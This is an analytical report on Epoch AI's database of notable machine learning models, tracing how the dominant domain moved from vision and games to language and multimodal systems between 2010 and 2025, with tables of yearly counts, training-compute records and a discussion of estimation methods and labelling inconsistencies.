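# How Notable AI Models Moved from Vision and Games to Language, 2010 to 2025, in Epoch AI's Data

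## What does Epoch AI's database record, and what makes a model notable?

Epoch AI is a nonprofit research institute that gathers data on artificial intelligence and forecasts its development. It maintains a public database of machine learning models, which are programs that learn a task from examples or practice instead of following rules written by a programmer. The entries run from experiments of the 1950s to current chatbots. Almost all have one or more labels for the kind of problem the model works on, such as vision, games or language, and sorting them by date shows how the field's focus changed. Many entries from the early 2010s are image recognisers, and a few years later some of the most expensive systems played board and video games. By 2025 the largest models work with language, often together with images. Epoch AI's choices about which models to include and how to label them affect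 how precisely the database can date this change.

### From 123 systems to 3,731

The collection predates Epoch AI. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) assembled 123 "milestone" systems published since 1952 to measure how fast the computing power behind machine learning had grown. Earlier attempts used far fewer cases (Amodei and Hernandez used 15 in 2018). According to Epoch AI's announcement at the time, the six authors and a seventh colleague, Edu Roldán, then became its founding team, with Jaime Sevilla as director. Epoch AI's *2022 impact report* gives the founding date as April 2022, but its website now gives 2021, perhaps counting from when the group began collecting data.

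In autumn 2023, Epoch AI's staff were planning to add 1,000 more systems to the database in a single drive, according to the *Epoch Database Guide*, the manual at the time. A year later, Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* reported over 800 notable models. By late November 2026, the database held 3,731 models, of which 1,128 (30%) met at least one criterion of notability, according to *Records*, Epoch AI's current guide to the data fields. Epoch AI's researchers found many of the rest while studying algorithmic progress (how much training methods have improved) or AI for biology, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025).

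### Parameters, training compute and the transformer

Most models in the database since 2010 are neural networks, which are essentially very long chains of multiplications and additions. The parameters are the numbers in the chain that training adjusts. During training, a computer runs data through the network, measures how far the output is from the desired one, changes every parameter slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in FLOP. One FLOP is a single floating-point operation, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. The totals are so large that they are written as powers of ten, such as 10^23, which is a one followed by 23 zeros.

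A transformer is a particular design of neural network, which researchers at Google published in 2017 and on which most later language models build. It cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and its "attention" layers let the network draw on the other tokens in a passage when it processes each one. The original transformer had about 213 million parameters. It also serves as a worked example in Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the part of the documentation on how the staff arrive at numbers that developers did not publish. Running one token forward through the network takes about 3.1 × 10^8 FLOP. Working backward from the error to the parameters takes about twice as much again, hence a factor of three. The developers trained for 300,000 steps on batches of 25,000 tokens, so:

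3.1 × 10^8 × 3 × 25,000 × 300,000 ≈ 7.0 × 10^18 FLOP

A shortcut for language models of this type is to multiply six by the number of parameters, the number of training tokens and the number of passes through the data. A second method multiplies the number of chips, the hours they ran, their peak speed and the fraction of that speed they reached in practice. Epoch AI tried both methods on Llama 2-70B, a language model that Meta released in 2023. The first gave 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP, based on 70 billion parameters and two trillion tokens, and the second gave 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP, based on 1.7 million chip-hours at 40% of peak speed. The two estimates are close, but Meta had disclosed a lot. When developers disclose almost nothing, the staff may infer compute by comparing the model's scores on standard tests with those of models whose compute they know.

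Epoch AI also uses training compute to define two subsets. Large-scale models are those above a fixed threshold of 10^23 FLOP. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) introduced this list with 81 models and another 86 that might belong on it. Frontier models are the largest of their day, so their threshold rises over time, but Epoch AI has not defined it consistently. In April 2025 it defined the frontier as the top five models by training compute at release. It has since changed this to the top ten in its FAQ, while its field guide of November 2026 still uses five.

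### The tests for inclusion and notability

A model must meet three criteria before Epoch AI considers whether it is notable. It must be reliably documented, it must learn rather than follow fixed rules, and someone must have trained it. The June 2026 version of Epoch AI's *Inclusion* gives two examples. The database includes the Stochastic Neural Analog Reinforcement Calculator, one of the first neural learning machines, even though it has no paper of its own. It excludes a historic theoretical work on the same kind of system because that work reports no trained model.

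A model counts as notable if it meets any one of six criteria, three of which are numerical. The numerical criteria are more than 5,000 citations for the model's paper, more than one million monthly users, and a training compute cost above $1 million in 2023 dollars or 1% of the cost of the most expensive model to date, whichever is larger. The cost threshold therefore rises with the cost of the most expensive model once that passes $100 million.

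A model meets the fourth criterion, state-of-the-art performance, if there is good reason to think it was the best in existence at some task of genuine interest. The evidence is normally a top score on a recognised benchmark, a standard test on which researchers compare models. A benchmark is recognised if it has 100 citations, ten submissions from at least three research groups, or a publication in a reputable peer-reviewed venue. The staff can waive the benchmark requirement. They accepted GraphCast, a weather model from Google DeepMind, because its developers had compared it with other forecasting models on a weather database, even though the database is not itself a benchmark.

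The fifth criterion, historical significance, covers models that did not outperform others in their own time. Many early neural networks performed worse than rival techniques but still shaped later work. The staff may also admit a model at their discretion if they consider it as notable as the others, for instance because it does an important task unusually cheaply for its quality. The field guide lists only the other five criteria as possible values in the notability column, so a user of the data may be unable to tell which models were admitted at the staff's discretion. A paper on how performance scales with compute in board games, for example, does not qualify as notable because it has few citations, uses small models and does not attempt a record.

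The criteria have changed since the collection began. Sevilla and colleagues required every system to advance the state of the art and also to have more than 1,000 citations, historical importance, an especially important advance or a notable deployment. They found these criteria too hard to assess for systems from 2020 onward, so they used what they called "a subjective selection" instead. The early 2024 manual still used the 1,000-citation threshold and had no criterion for training cost. High training cost was a criterion by October 2024, and the citation threshold is 5,000 in the June 2026 documentation.

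Epoch AI's *Changelog* does not mention either change. As of May 2026 it contained three entries, from June 2024, May 2025 and July 2025, on matters such as the confidence ratings, column order and the scope of the documentation. Epoch AI's FAQ answers also contradict each other. In one, Epoch AI defines a notable model by four criteria, which include 1,000 citations but not cost. In another, it counts models that cost over a million dollars to develop as notable. Both answers were already there in January 2025.

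An outsider cannot easily tell which threshold Epoch's staff applied to a given entry, or whether they reassessed older entries when the rule changed. A higher citation threshold most affects recent models, because citations take years to accumulate, and fields where papers collect fewer of them. A model can meet a cost test on the day of its release, but that test favours whichever domain attracts the most money. Many models will qualify on other grounds, which limits these effects, though it is hard to say by how much.

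### Domain labels and double counting

The domain field records the broad area in which a model works. "Language" covers translation, question answering and text generation, and a separate task field records the specific tasks. Epoch AI has filled in the domain for 98% of entries (3,658 of 3,731), so missing labels are a minor problem. Models with several domain labels are a larger one.

CLIP, which OpenAI released in January 2021, learned to match pictures with the text that goes with them. In a list of notable models with known training compute, Epoch AI labels it Multimodal, Vision, Language and Video, so a count by domain can include CLIP four times. If a year had ten notable models, CLIP and nine with one label each, its domain counts would add up to thirteen.

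Nor are the labels even from one model to the next, as a few rows from the same list show:

| Model | Developer | Released | Domain labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | OpenAI | January 2021 | Multimodal, Vision, Language, Video |
| DALL-E | OpenAI | January 2021 | Image generation |
| VILA-13B | NVIDIA, MIT | December 2023 | Multimodal |
| VILA1.5-13B | NVIDIA, MIT | May 2024 | Multimodal, Language, Vision |
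| NVLM-D 72B | NVIDIA | October 2024 | Vision, Language |

VILA-13B is counted in one domain and its direct successor in three. NVLM-D handles both images and text but lacks the Multimodal label, so anyone counting multimodal models has to choose between using that label and using the combination of Vision and Language. Whether DALL-E, which generates images from written descriptions, needs the label is more debatable. Our World in Data, a publication that charts long-run trends, defines multimodal systems by their inputs in *Share of notable AI systems by domain*, and by that definition a text-to-image model could fairly go without it.

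Many readers will see Epoch AI's data through charts like Our World in Data's *Annual number of AI systems by domain* (2025), which counts each notable model under every domain it carries and merges domains with fewer than ten systems into "Other". Sevilla and colleagues used the same cut-off in 2022, when multimodal systems fell below it and were grouped in "Other" with speech, driving, robotics and recommender systems. Multimodal now has its own category, so a chart from 2022 and one from 2026 can differ in their categories as well as their data. In January 2026, Our World in Data still described the selection using the 2022 criteria, including 1,000 citations, although it had just downloaded the current file.

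### How models enter the database, and what is missing

Epoch AI's staff find older models through literature reviews, histories of AI, highly cited conference papers, the bibliographies of notable papers and other people's datasets. To find new ones, they follow the news, benchmarks and announcements from the main laboratories, and run a weekly automated Google search for new releases, which they supplement by hand. Prominent models normally appear in the database within days, but less prominent ones can take months, so the database always has fewer recent models than it eventually will. When a developer releases a model in several sizes, Epoch AI prefers to enter the one that used the most compute, and adds the others only if they are notable in their own right.

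Epoch AI acknowledges that its coverage is uneven. It considers its coverage most thorough for language and vision models since 2018, fair but less thorough for the same two domains between 2010 and 2018, and quite sparse before 2010. Coverage is probably worse for more specialised domains, such as audio generation. The 368 biology models that Epoch AI had in June 2025 came mainly from a single literature review, according to its *Biology AI Models Documentation*. A jump in a domain's count can therefore reflect more data collection as much as more research.

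The data also has biases that more searching would not remove. Sevilla and colleagues warned in 2022 that their selection leaned toward systems described in academic publications and in English, and that subjective judgments of notability tend to favor large and recent models. Epoch AI notes that in the later data, too, models with less compute are less likely to meet its notability criteria or to have public documentation.

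The data on training compute are much less complete than the domain labels. Epoch AI has a figure for 1,429 of the 3,731 models, or 38%, and many of those are estimates. Each entry has a confidence rating. Since June 2024, "Confident" has meant that the staff are 90% sure the true value is within a factor of 3 of the recorded one, "Likely" within a factor of 10, and "Speculative" within a factor of about 30. The rating describes the least certain of compute, parameters and dataset size, which is usually compute. An entry can be rated Confident even if the staff had to guess how efficiently the chips ran, because the plausible range is narrow.

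Epoch AI's example of a Speculative estimate is GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. OpenAI did not publish the hardware or the length of training, so the estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP relies on secondhand reports of both. A factor of 30 either way gives a range from about 7 × 10^23 to 6 × 10^26 FLOP. Llama 2-70B, at roughly 8 × 10^23 FLOP, falls just inside the lower end.

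## When did language overtake vision and games in the number of notable models?

In Epoch AI's data, language models outnumber both vision models and game-playing models in every year from 2017 onward. Their lead in 2017 depends on a handful of small models whose developers were competing for records in text prediction. Without those models, games are the most common domain that year. Language leads in 2018 even without models of this kind, so 2018 is the safer date for when language overtook the other two.

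### Counts by year

The yearly figures below come from a list of 443 notable models published with Epoch AI's analysis of growth in training compute since 2010, although the accompanying text still gives the total as 428. The list ends on 5 September 2025 and includes only models with a compute estimate, so it omits many from the earlier years. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025*, from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, draws on the same database as the list. According to the report, the database had 58 notable models for 2017 and 51 for 2018 as of March 2025. The list has only 20 and 24 for those years. For 2024 the difference is much smaller, with 61 models in the database and 54 in the list.

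The table counts each model once. Any model with the Multimodal label counts as multimodal, and every other model counts under its first label. "Other" combines speech, audio, video, robotics, weather and a few smaller domains.

| Year | Vision | Language | Games | Multimodal | Biology | Image generation | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
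| 2011 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 2012 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| 2013 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| 2014 | 8 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 14 |
| 2015 | 7 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 11 |
| 2016 | 7 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| 2017 | 3 | 10 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| 2018 | 3 | 17 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 24 |
| 2019 | 2 | 24 | 7 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 38 |
| 2020 | 3 | 21 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 32 |
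| 2021 | 13 | 27 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 62 |
| 2022 | 5 | 30 | 0 | 4 | 9 | 8 | 3 | 59 |
| 2023 | 6 | 26 | 0 | 15 | 7 | 2 | 8 | 64 |
| 2024 | 3 | 30 | 0 | 12 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 54 |
| 2025 (to 5 September) | 1 | 12 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 22 |

Vision accounts for 15 of the 18 models from 2010 to 2012. Ten of those 15 came from two places, the University of Toronto and the Swiss institute IDSIA. Some entries are versions of the same work. Dropout, a training technique from Toronto that switches off random parts of a network, appears three times in 2012, once for each image collection the researchers tried it on.

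Language overtook vision and games in 2017, when there were ten language models, one more than vision and games combined. Language had also led in 2013, by five models to three, but vision led for the next three years. Of the 40 models from 2014 to 2016, 22 were for vision, 12 for language and three for games, though vision led by only one model in 2016. In 2018 there were 17 language models and five for vision and games combined. Vision has not reached half the language total in any year since.

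Games were never the most common domain, and they matter in this history more for the compute that a few systems used than for their number. The list has 21 game-playing models, 13 of them from 2017 and 2019, and one of those 13 is a second training run of OpenAI Five, a system that plays the video game Dota 2. There are none from 2020, and the last two with games as their first label, both from DeepMind, date from 2021. Sevilla and colleagues, who had only 13 game-playing systems in their data, found steady growth in compute for vision and language but no consistent trend for games. They suggested that there might be too little data, that each game might be its own domain, or that researchers had not pushed forward in games as systematically as elsewhere.

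### How firm is the 2017 crossover?

Five of the ten language models from 2017 have "WT2" in their names, short for WikiText-2, a benchmark of about two million words from Wikipedia. A model scores well on it by giving high probability to the word that comes next. All five are variations on one design, AWD-LSTM, which Salesforce published in August 2017 and four other groups modified in turn over the next three months. An LSTM is an older kind of neural network that reads text one word at a time. Two more entries, EI-REHN-1000D and ISS, belong to the same line of small text-prediction models. Removing all seven leaves three language models for the year: the original transformer and two others, all built for translation.

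| Models counted | Language 2017 | Games 2017 | Vision 2017 | Language 2018 | Games 2018 | Vision 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10 | 6 | 3 | 17 | 2 | 3 |
| Without names marked WT2 | 5 | 6 | 3 | 14 | 2 | 3 |
| Without any WikiText or similar text-prediction models | 3 | 6 | 3 | 7 | 2 | 3 |
| Only models above 10^18 FLOP | 4 | 6 | 2 | 8 | 2 | 2 |

The second and third rows are somewhat unfair to language, since they remove near-duplicates from language but not from other domains. The games total for 2017 includes AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master, two versions of DeepMind's Go program dated one day apart. If they counted as one, language and games would tie at five in the second row. The last row drops models below a fixed amount of training compute in every domain and gives the same order, as does a threshold ten times higher. With numbers this small, a few decisions about which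 models get their own entries can change the leader in 2017, but not in 2018.

These small models can count as notable because Epoch AI requires only a top score on a recognised benchmark, however small the model or the improvement. So a benchmark whose record is broken several times a year adds several notable models a year. The way Epoch AI's staff search for models may also increase the number, since Sevilla and colleagues listed Papers With Code, a website that ranked models by benchmark score, among their sources in 2022. The WikiText entries may also have come from Epoch AI's research on algorithmic progress, though this is unclear.

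Sevilla and colleagues expected a larger collection to include a higher share of less-cited papers with small compute budgets, and noted that recent papers of this kind are easier to find than old ones. Their selection for 2009 to early 2022 had 36 language systems, 25 vision systems, 13 game-playing systems and 19 others, so language made up 39%. In the newer list, language makes up 48% of the 244 models from 2010 to 2021. Vision's share is similar in both (27% in the earlier selection and 26% in the newer list), while games' share is lower in the newer list (9%, compared with 14%). Some of language's lead over these years therefore came from later additions to the data, but language was already the largest domain in the smaller selection.

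### Other counts

Epoch AI's full database, which includes models that are not notable, also suggests a change around 2018. In June 2026, Epoch AI counted 131 language models and 152 vision models for 2010–2018, and 1,801 language models and 536 vision models since 2018. These totals cover periods too long to identify the year of the change, but they do not depend on the notability criteria or on compute estimates. More thorough coverage since 2018 may explain some of the increase, but it would not by itself explain why the number of language models grew about fourteenfold between the two periods and the number of vision models only three and a half times.

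Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* (2023) counted 38 significant systems released in 2022, one of them without a domain, using the version of Epoch AI's data available at the time. Of the other 37, 23 were language systems (62%), four were multimodal, three generated drawings, and two each worked on vision and speech. Biology did not appear as a category.

The newer list has 59 models for 2022. Language accounts for 30 of them (51%), and biology is second with nine. Later collection lowered language's share for 2022, although it had raised the share for 2010–2021. Language leads by a wide margin in both versions, but its share could easily change by ten percentage points from one year to the next just because of what the staff happened to be collecting.

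Stanford HAI's 2025 edition does not count notable models by domain, but it does classify research papers by topic, and among those papers vision was well ahead of language in 2023. About 115,000 English-language AI papers in computer science that year dealt with computer vision (47% of the total), and about 41,000 (17%) dealt with natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language. A paper could have several topics. According to Stanford HAI's earlier report, the Chinese Academy of Sciences published more papers than any other institution in both fields in 2021, with 562 on vision and 182 on language.

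So the shift took place among the models that Epoch AI selects for their performance, influence, use or cost. Researchers in general had not moved out of vision, at least by 2023. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) similarly warns that Epoch AI's selection is not a census of all AI models.

### Multimodal models, biology and image generation

The first multimodal entry is OpenAI's CLIP, from January 2021. The data include five multimodal models from that year, four from 2022 and 15 from 2023, when they overtook vision models. Nine of those 15 appeared between 27 October and 12 December 2023, including GPT-4 Turbo and two versions of Google's Gemini. Researchers built several others, such as LLaVA and SPHINX, by adding an image-processing component to an existing language model.

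Six of the ten models that count as vision from 2023 to 2025 also have the Language label, and in practice they handle images and text together. If they counted as multimodal, the multimodal totals would be 17, 15 and 9 for the three years, and no vision-only models would remain after 2023. Work on images continued, with 16 of 54 models in 2024 and 9 of 22 in 2025 having a Vision label, alone or alongside others. Among notable models, vision had largely become something that language models could also do, rather than a separate domain.

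The trend for language also changes when every label counts. Under the single-label rule, the number of language models was flat from 2021 to 2024, at 27, 30, 26 and 30. Counting every model with a Language label gives 32, 34, 41 and 45, because nearly all the multimodal models have one. A chart that uses every label, such as Our World in Data's, therefore shows language still rising in years when the number of text-only models was not growing. In 2025, 21 of the 22 models on the list have a Language label, and the exception is a weather model from Google DeepMind.

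Biology grew from two models in 2019 to nine in 2022, and had more entries than vision in 2020, 2022 and 2023. Image generation grew from none in 2020 to six in 2021 and eight in 2022, the year of DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion. The list does not separate image generation from vision consistently. A 2013 model from the University of Amsterdam appears under the name "Image generation" but is labeled Vision, as is a 2021 image generator from Berkeley.

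Both domains shrink after 2022. The data includes three biology models and one image generator for 2024, and none of either for 2025. The decline may not be real, since models that qualify through citations tend to be added late. Stanford HAI gives the same caution about academic models, of which Epoch AI had identified none for 2024. Later additions could raise the figures for 2024 and 2025, as they did for biology in 2022.

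### Did transformers cause the shift?

Our World in Data's *Language-based AI systems have grown rapidly in recent years* attributes the shift mainly to better algorithms, above all the transformer, and notes that the rapid growth began around the time the transformer was introduced in 2017. The proposed explanation is that transformers make better use of context. In a sentence about money being safe in the bank, for example, the surrounding words show that "bank" means a financial institution and not the side of a river. Better use of context improved translation and text generation, which made language a more productive field to work in.

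The designs of the listed models support crediting transformers for language's lead only from 2018 onward. Only one of the ten language models from 2017 is a transformer, the original. Most of the rest are LSTMs or similar networks, so transformers cannot explain why language came first that year. Seven of the 17 language models from 2018 were transformers, including OpenAI's GPT-1 and Google's BERT, as were 18 of the 24 from 2019. Language had nearly caught up with vision in 2016, before the transformer existed, so the transformer did not start the rise, though it probably did much to sustain and widen the lead.

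Transformers also spread beyond language. Google's ViT-Huge applied the design to images in 2020, and biology models such as ProtBERT-BFD apply it to protein sequences, treating the chain of amino acids much like a sentence. The transformer alone may therefore not explain why language gained so much more than the other domains that adopted it. The supply of text on the internet may have contributed, as may commercial demand. Sevilla and colleagues observed in 2022 that DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero and AlphaStar, which played Go and the video game StarCraft II, had attracted a great deal of media attention, while OpenAI was already charging customers to use its language model GPT-3.

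Companies also took over much of the work from universities during these years. Academia released most of the significant systems until 2014, but in 2022 industry released 32 and academia three, according to Stanford HAI's 2023 report. If companies prefer models they can sell, this shift alone could have moved the count toward language. Yearly totals cannot separate the effect of this shift from that of the transformer, because both happened at the same time. A better test would compare how quickly each domain grew after its researchers adopted transformers, and check whether the number of language models grew faster at companies than at universities.

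## When did language and multimodal models become the largest training runs?

In Epoch AI's current data, AlphaStar, a game-playing system from October 2019, was the last model outside language to set a record for training compute. OpenAI's GPT-3 passed it in May 2020, and only language and multimodal models have set records since. Multimodal models have held the record since March 2023, although that date is less certain because the developers of the largest models now rarely disclose their compute. The 2020 date depends on how Epoch AI counts the compute for an earlier game-playing system, AlphaGo Zero. Epoch AI has cut that figure by a factor of several hundred, and under the old figure language models may have taken the record as late as August 2021.

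### Successive records

The table shows each model since 2016 that used more training compute than any before it, according to the same Epoch AI list as the yearly counts above. If a developer released two record-breaking models on the same day, the table shows only the larger.

| Date | Model | Developer | Domain | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2016 | AlphaGo Lee | DeepMind | Games | 1.9 × 10^21 |
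| September 2016 | GNMT | Google | Language | 6.6 × 10^21 |
| May 2018 | ResNeXt-101 32x48d | Facebook | Vision | 8.7 × 10^21 |
| September 2019 | Megatron-BERT | NVIDIA | Language | 2.2 × 10^22 |
| October 2019 | T5-11B | Google | Language | 3.3 × 10^22 |
| October 2019 | AlphaStar | DeepMind | Games | 1.1 × 10^23 |
| May 2020 | GPT-3 | OpenAI | Language | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| August 2021 | Jurassic-1-Jumbo | AI21 Labs | Language | 3.7 × 10^23 |
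| September 2021 | FLAN 137B | Google | Language | 2.0 × 10^24 |
| April 2022 | PaLM | Google | Language | 2.5 × 10^24 |
| June 2022 | Minerva | Google | Language | 2.7 × 10^24 |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | OpenAI | Multimodal | 2.1 × 10^25 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | OpenAI | Multimodal | 2.2 × 10^25 |
| December 2023 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google DeepMind | Multimodal | 5.0 × 10^25 |
| February 2025 | Grok 3 | xAI | Multimodal | 3.5 × 10^26 |
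| July 2025 | Grok 4 | xAI | Multimodal | 5.0 × 10^26 |

Language models had already held the record for the largest training run for most of the time between January 2013 and October 2015, and GNMT, Google's translation system, held it for 20 months. A vision or game-playing system took the record back each time, but none has done so since GPT-3. Language models may have matched the record slightly before GPT-3, since Google's chatbot Meena, from January 2020, has the same training compute as AlphaStar to two digits.

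The training compute listed for FLAN is probably too high, because LaMDA, a Google language model of the same size, is listed at only 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP. If FLAN's figure were lower, the next records would belong to two other language models, Megatron-Turing NLG in October 2021 and ERNIE 3.0 Titan that December.

A single expensive project can set a record even if its domain as a whole has hardly changed. The ten largest models to date give a steadier picture:

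| Ten largest models at the end of | Games | Vision | Language | Multimodal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| 2017 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 2018 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 2019 | 3 | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| 2020 | 2 | 1 | 7 | 0 |
| 2021 | 0–1 | 0 | 9–10 | 0 |
| 2022 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 2023 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 3 |
| 2024 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| 2025 (to 5 September) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 8 |

The figure for 2021 is a range because AlphaStar and Meena tie for tenth place. Games never had the most models, but at the end of 2017 they accounted for six of the ten largest training runs. Language went from two of the ten to six during 2019, a year or two after it came to have the most models. Five of those six are versions of NVIDIA's Megatron or Google's T5. If each family of models is counted only once, language still has six of the ten, because older language models take the open places.

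### Growth rates

To compare growth rates, Sevilla and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of training compute in each domain from 2009 to 2022. Compute doubled every 6.0 months in vision (95% confidence interval 5.1 to 7.4 months) and every 4.8 months in language (4.1 to 6.2 months). The intervals overlap, so these data do not establish that language was growing faster. For games, the interval ran from minus 4.1 to 35.5 months, which is too wide to show whether compute was rising. By 2022, though, the fitted line for language had reached about 2 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly 30 times the 6 × 10^21 FLOP for vision.

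Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) found a much sharper break in *Machine Learning Model Sizes and the Parameter Gap*, but they measured parameters. Language models grew by seven orders of magnitude between 1950 and 2018 and by another five, a factor of 100,000, in the next four years. Vision models grew by seven orders of magnitude from 1950 to 2022, and the growth of game-playing models appeared to slow after 2018.

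Parameter counts can be a poor guide to compute because some designs use only part of the network for each token. Google's Switch, from January 2021, has over a trillion parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion, but it used about a quarter as much compute. Villalobos and colleagues thought that language models' large size relative to their compute might help explain why growth in model size accelerated around 2018, after growth in compute had accelerated around 2015.

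In May 2024, Epoch AI estimated when language models caught up with the largest models of any kind. It used language models from June 2017 onward that ranked among the ten largest language models at release. It fitted two growth rates to their training compute and estimated the date of the break between them. The best estimate was June 2020, with a 90% confidence interval from April 2019 to December 2021. After the break, training compute for these models grew about fivefold a year (3.1 to 7.3), close to the rate for frontier models in general. Training compute for notable language models as a whole had grown 9.5-fold a year since June 2017.

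In Epoch AI's interpretation, language models started small and grew unusually fast until they were as large as any other models in the field, after which they could grow only as fast as the frontier itself. The analysis finds a slowdown among language models but does not compare them with other domains. However, the slowdown coincides with GPT-3 and comes soon after language models took most of the top ten places. Later data also fit the slower rate. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that frontier language models have grown fivefold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in total.

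### The gap between vision and language

According to Epoch AI, the largest vision and language models had similar training compute before 2020. This fits the two years before GPT-3 well, but earlier years less well. In May 2018, the largest vision model had used 1.3 times as much compute as the largest language model. In late 2019, the largest language model was ahead by the same ratio, with T5-11B at 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP and Noisy Student, an image classifier from Google and Carnegie Mellon University, at 2.6 × 10^22. In December 2014, however, the largest language model had used about 25 times as much compute as the largest vision model.

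GPT-3 widened the gap, using 12 times as much training compute as the largest vision model at the time. By mid-2022 the ratio was about 34, with PaLM at 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP and Google's CoCa, the largest vision model, at 7.3 × 10^22. Much of this gap depends on Epoch AI's decision to label image generators separately. Google's image generator Parti, released in June 2022, used 5.1 × 10^23 FLOP, and counting it as vision would reduce PaLM's lead to a factor of five. The gap would still have widened again by November 2023, with the release of Inflection-2, a text-only model that used about 20 times as much compute as Parti.

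Epoch AI concludes that standalone vision models never caught up in training compute, and that the largest models added vision as an extra ability. In April 2022, DeepMind's Flamingo became the first multimodal model to use more compute than every vision-only model. It used 2.2 × 10^23 FLOP, almost four times as much as the largest vision-only model at the time. GPT-4 used about 110 times as much compute as ViT-22B, a very large image model that Google had published a month earlier.

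Multimodal models have such high totals partly because developers often build them from finished language models, and Epoch AI includes the compute of any pretrained component in a model's total. LLaVA-OV-72B, from August 2024, has the same figure as Qwen2-72B, the language model it builds on (3.0 × 10^24 FLOP), so training it to handle images added very little. Epoch AI nevertheless places it in the vision series of its comparison because the entry lacks a Language label. The Multimodal label therefore describes what a model can do but gives little indication of how much of its compute went into images. Outsiders do not know that share for GPT-4 or Gemini.

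### The revised figure for AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero, from October 2017, learned Go by playing against itself. Sevilla and colleagues cited Alex Lyzhov's finding that GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. That implies about 2 × 10^23 FLOP for AlphaGo Zero. Their own data gave a somewhat higher figure, which made AlphaGo Zero the largest training run until August 2021. Epoch AI's current figure is 6.5 × 10^20 FLOP, about 1/480 of GPT-3's compute.

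Epoch AI's changelog does not mention the revision, but the settings that DeepMind published in 2017 point to a likely reason. AlphaGo Zero used compute in two ways. It ran its network about 1,600 times per move to look ahead while playing, and it then learned from positions in the finished games. The network has 80 main layers, each of which applies 256 filters, three points wide and three high, across a board of 19 by 19 points. Ignoring the smaller layers, one run of the network takes:

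80 × 2 × 19² × 3² × 256² ≈ 3.4 × 10^10 FLOP

DeepMind trained the network on 3.1 million batches of 2,048 positions. Learning from a position costs three times as much as a single run, as with the transformer, so the learning took:

3.4 × 10^10 × 3 × 3.1 million × 2,048 ≈ 6.5 × 10^20 FLOP

The system also played 29 million games against itself. At about 200 moves per game, the playing took:

3.4 × 10^10 × 1,600 × 200 × 29 million ≈ 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP

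The compute used for learning alone matches Epoch AI's current figure, and the compute used to play the games accounts for the old one. Epoch AI therefore seems to have stopped counting the games. This would fit its written method, which multiplies the compute for a run by the number of training examples and does not mention the compute used to generate them. The change probably came after May 2024, when Epoch AI still excluded AlphaGo Zero and the related AlphaGo Master from its frontier trend as outliers, on the grounds that most of their compute had gone into simulating games.

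Either figure is defensible. People had already written the text that GPT-3 learned from, whereas AlphaGo Zero had to generate its own examples by playing games, so leaving out the compute for those games makes the two systems more comparable. But DeepMind needed the games to train AlphaGo Zero and had to pay for them. Sevilla and colleagues quoted rough cost estimates of $35 million for AlphaGo Zero, $12 million for AlphaStar and $4.6 million for GPT-3, so by cost, language had not overtaken games in 2020.

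Epoch AI may also treat game-playing systems inconsistently. It lists AlphaGo Lee, an earlier and weaker program, with three times the compute of AlphaGo Zero. Sevilla and colleagues expected most of their estimates to be accurate within a factor of about two, but changing what counts as training can change an estimate by far more.

Restoring only the old figures for AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master would remove ResNeXt, Megatron-BERT, T5 and AlphaStar from the table of records. Language would take the record for good in May 2020 by Lyzhov's ratio, or in August 2021 by the 2022 data. It would have four of the ten largest models at the end of 2019, five a year later and nine at the end of 2021. Epoch AI's mid-2020 estimate would not change, because that analysis used only language models. Its confidence interval includes both May 2020 and August 2021. The records from September 2021 onward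 would also stay the same.

### How reliable are the recent estimates?

The date for multimodal models is uncertain because their developers have not published the training compute. At the low end of its estimated range, GPT-4 would have used less compute than PaLM, and the first multimodal model to set the record might then be Gemini 1.0 Ultra, in December 2023. In July 2024 Meta released Llama 3.1-405B, a text-only model, and published its compute as 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. If the estimate for Gemini is about a third too high, Llama held the record until Grok 3 was released in February 2025. Grok 3 used an estimated nine times the compute of Llama 3.1-405B, so its estimate could be much further off without changing which model ranks higher.

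In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that people generally overestimate the compute used to train its Claude models, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. He said that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10^26 FLOP, and some far less. His statement accompanied *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, an article by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Kaplan published data on how well each generation of Claude predicts text, along with internal capability scores.

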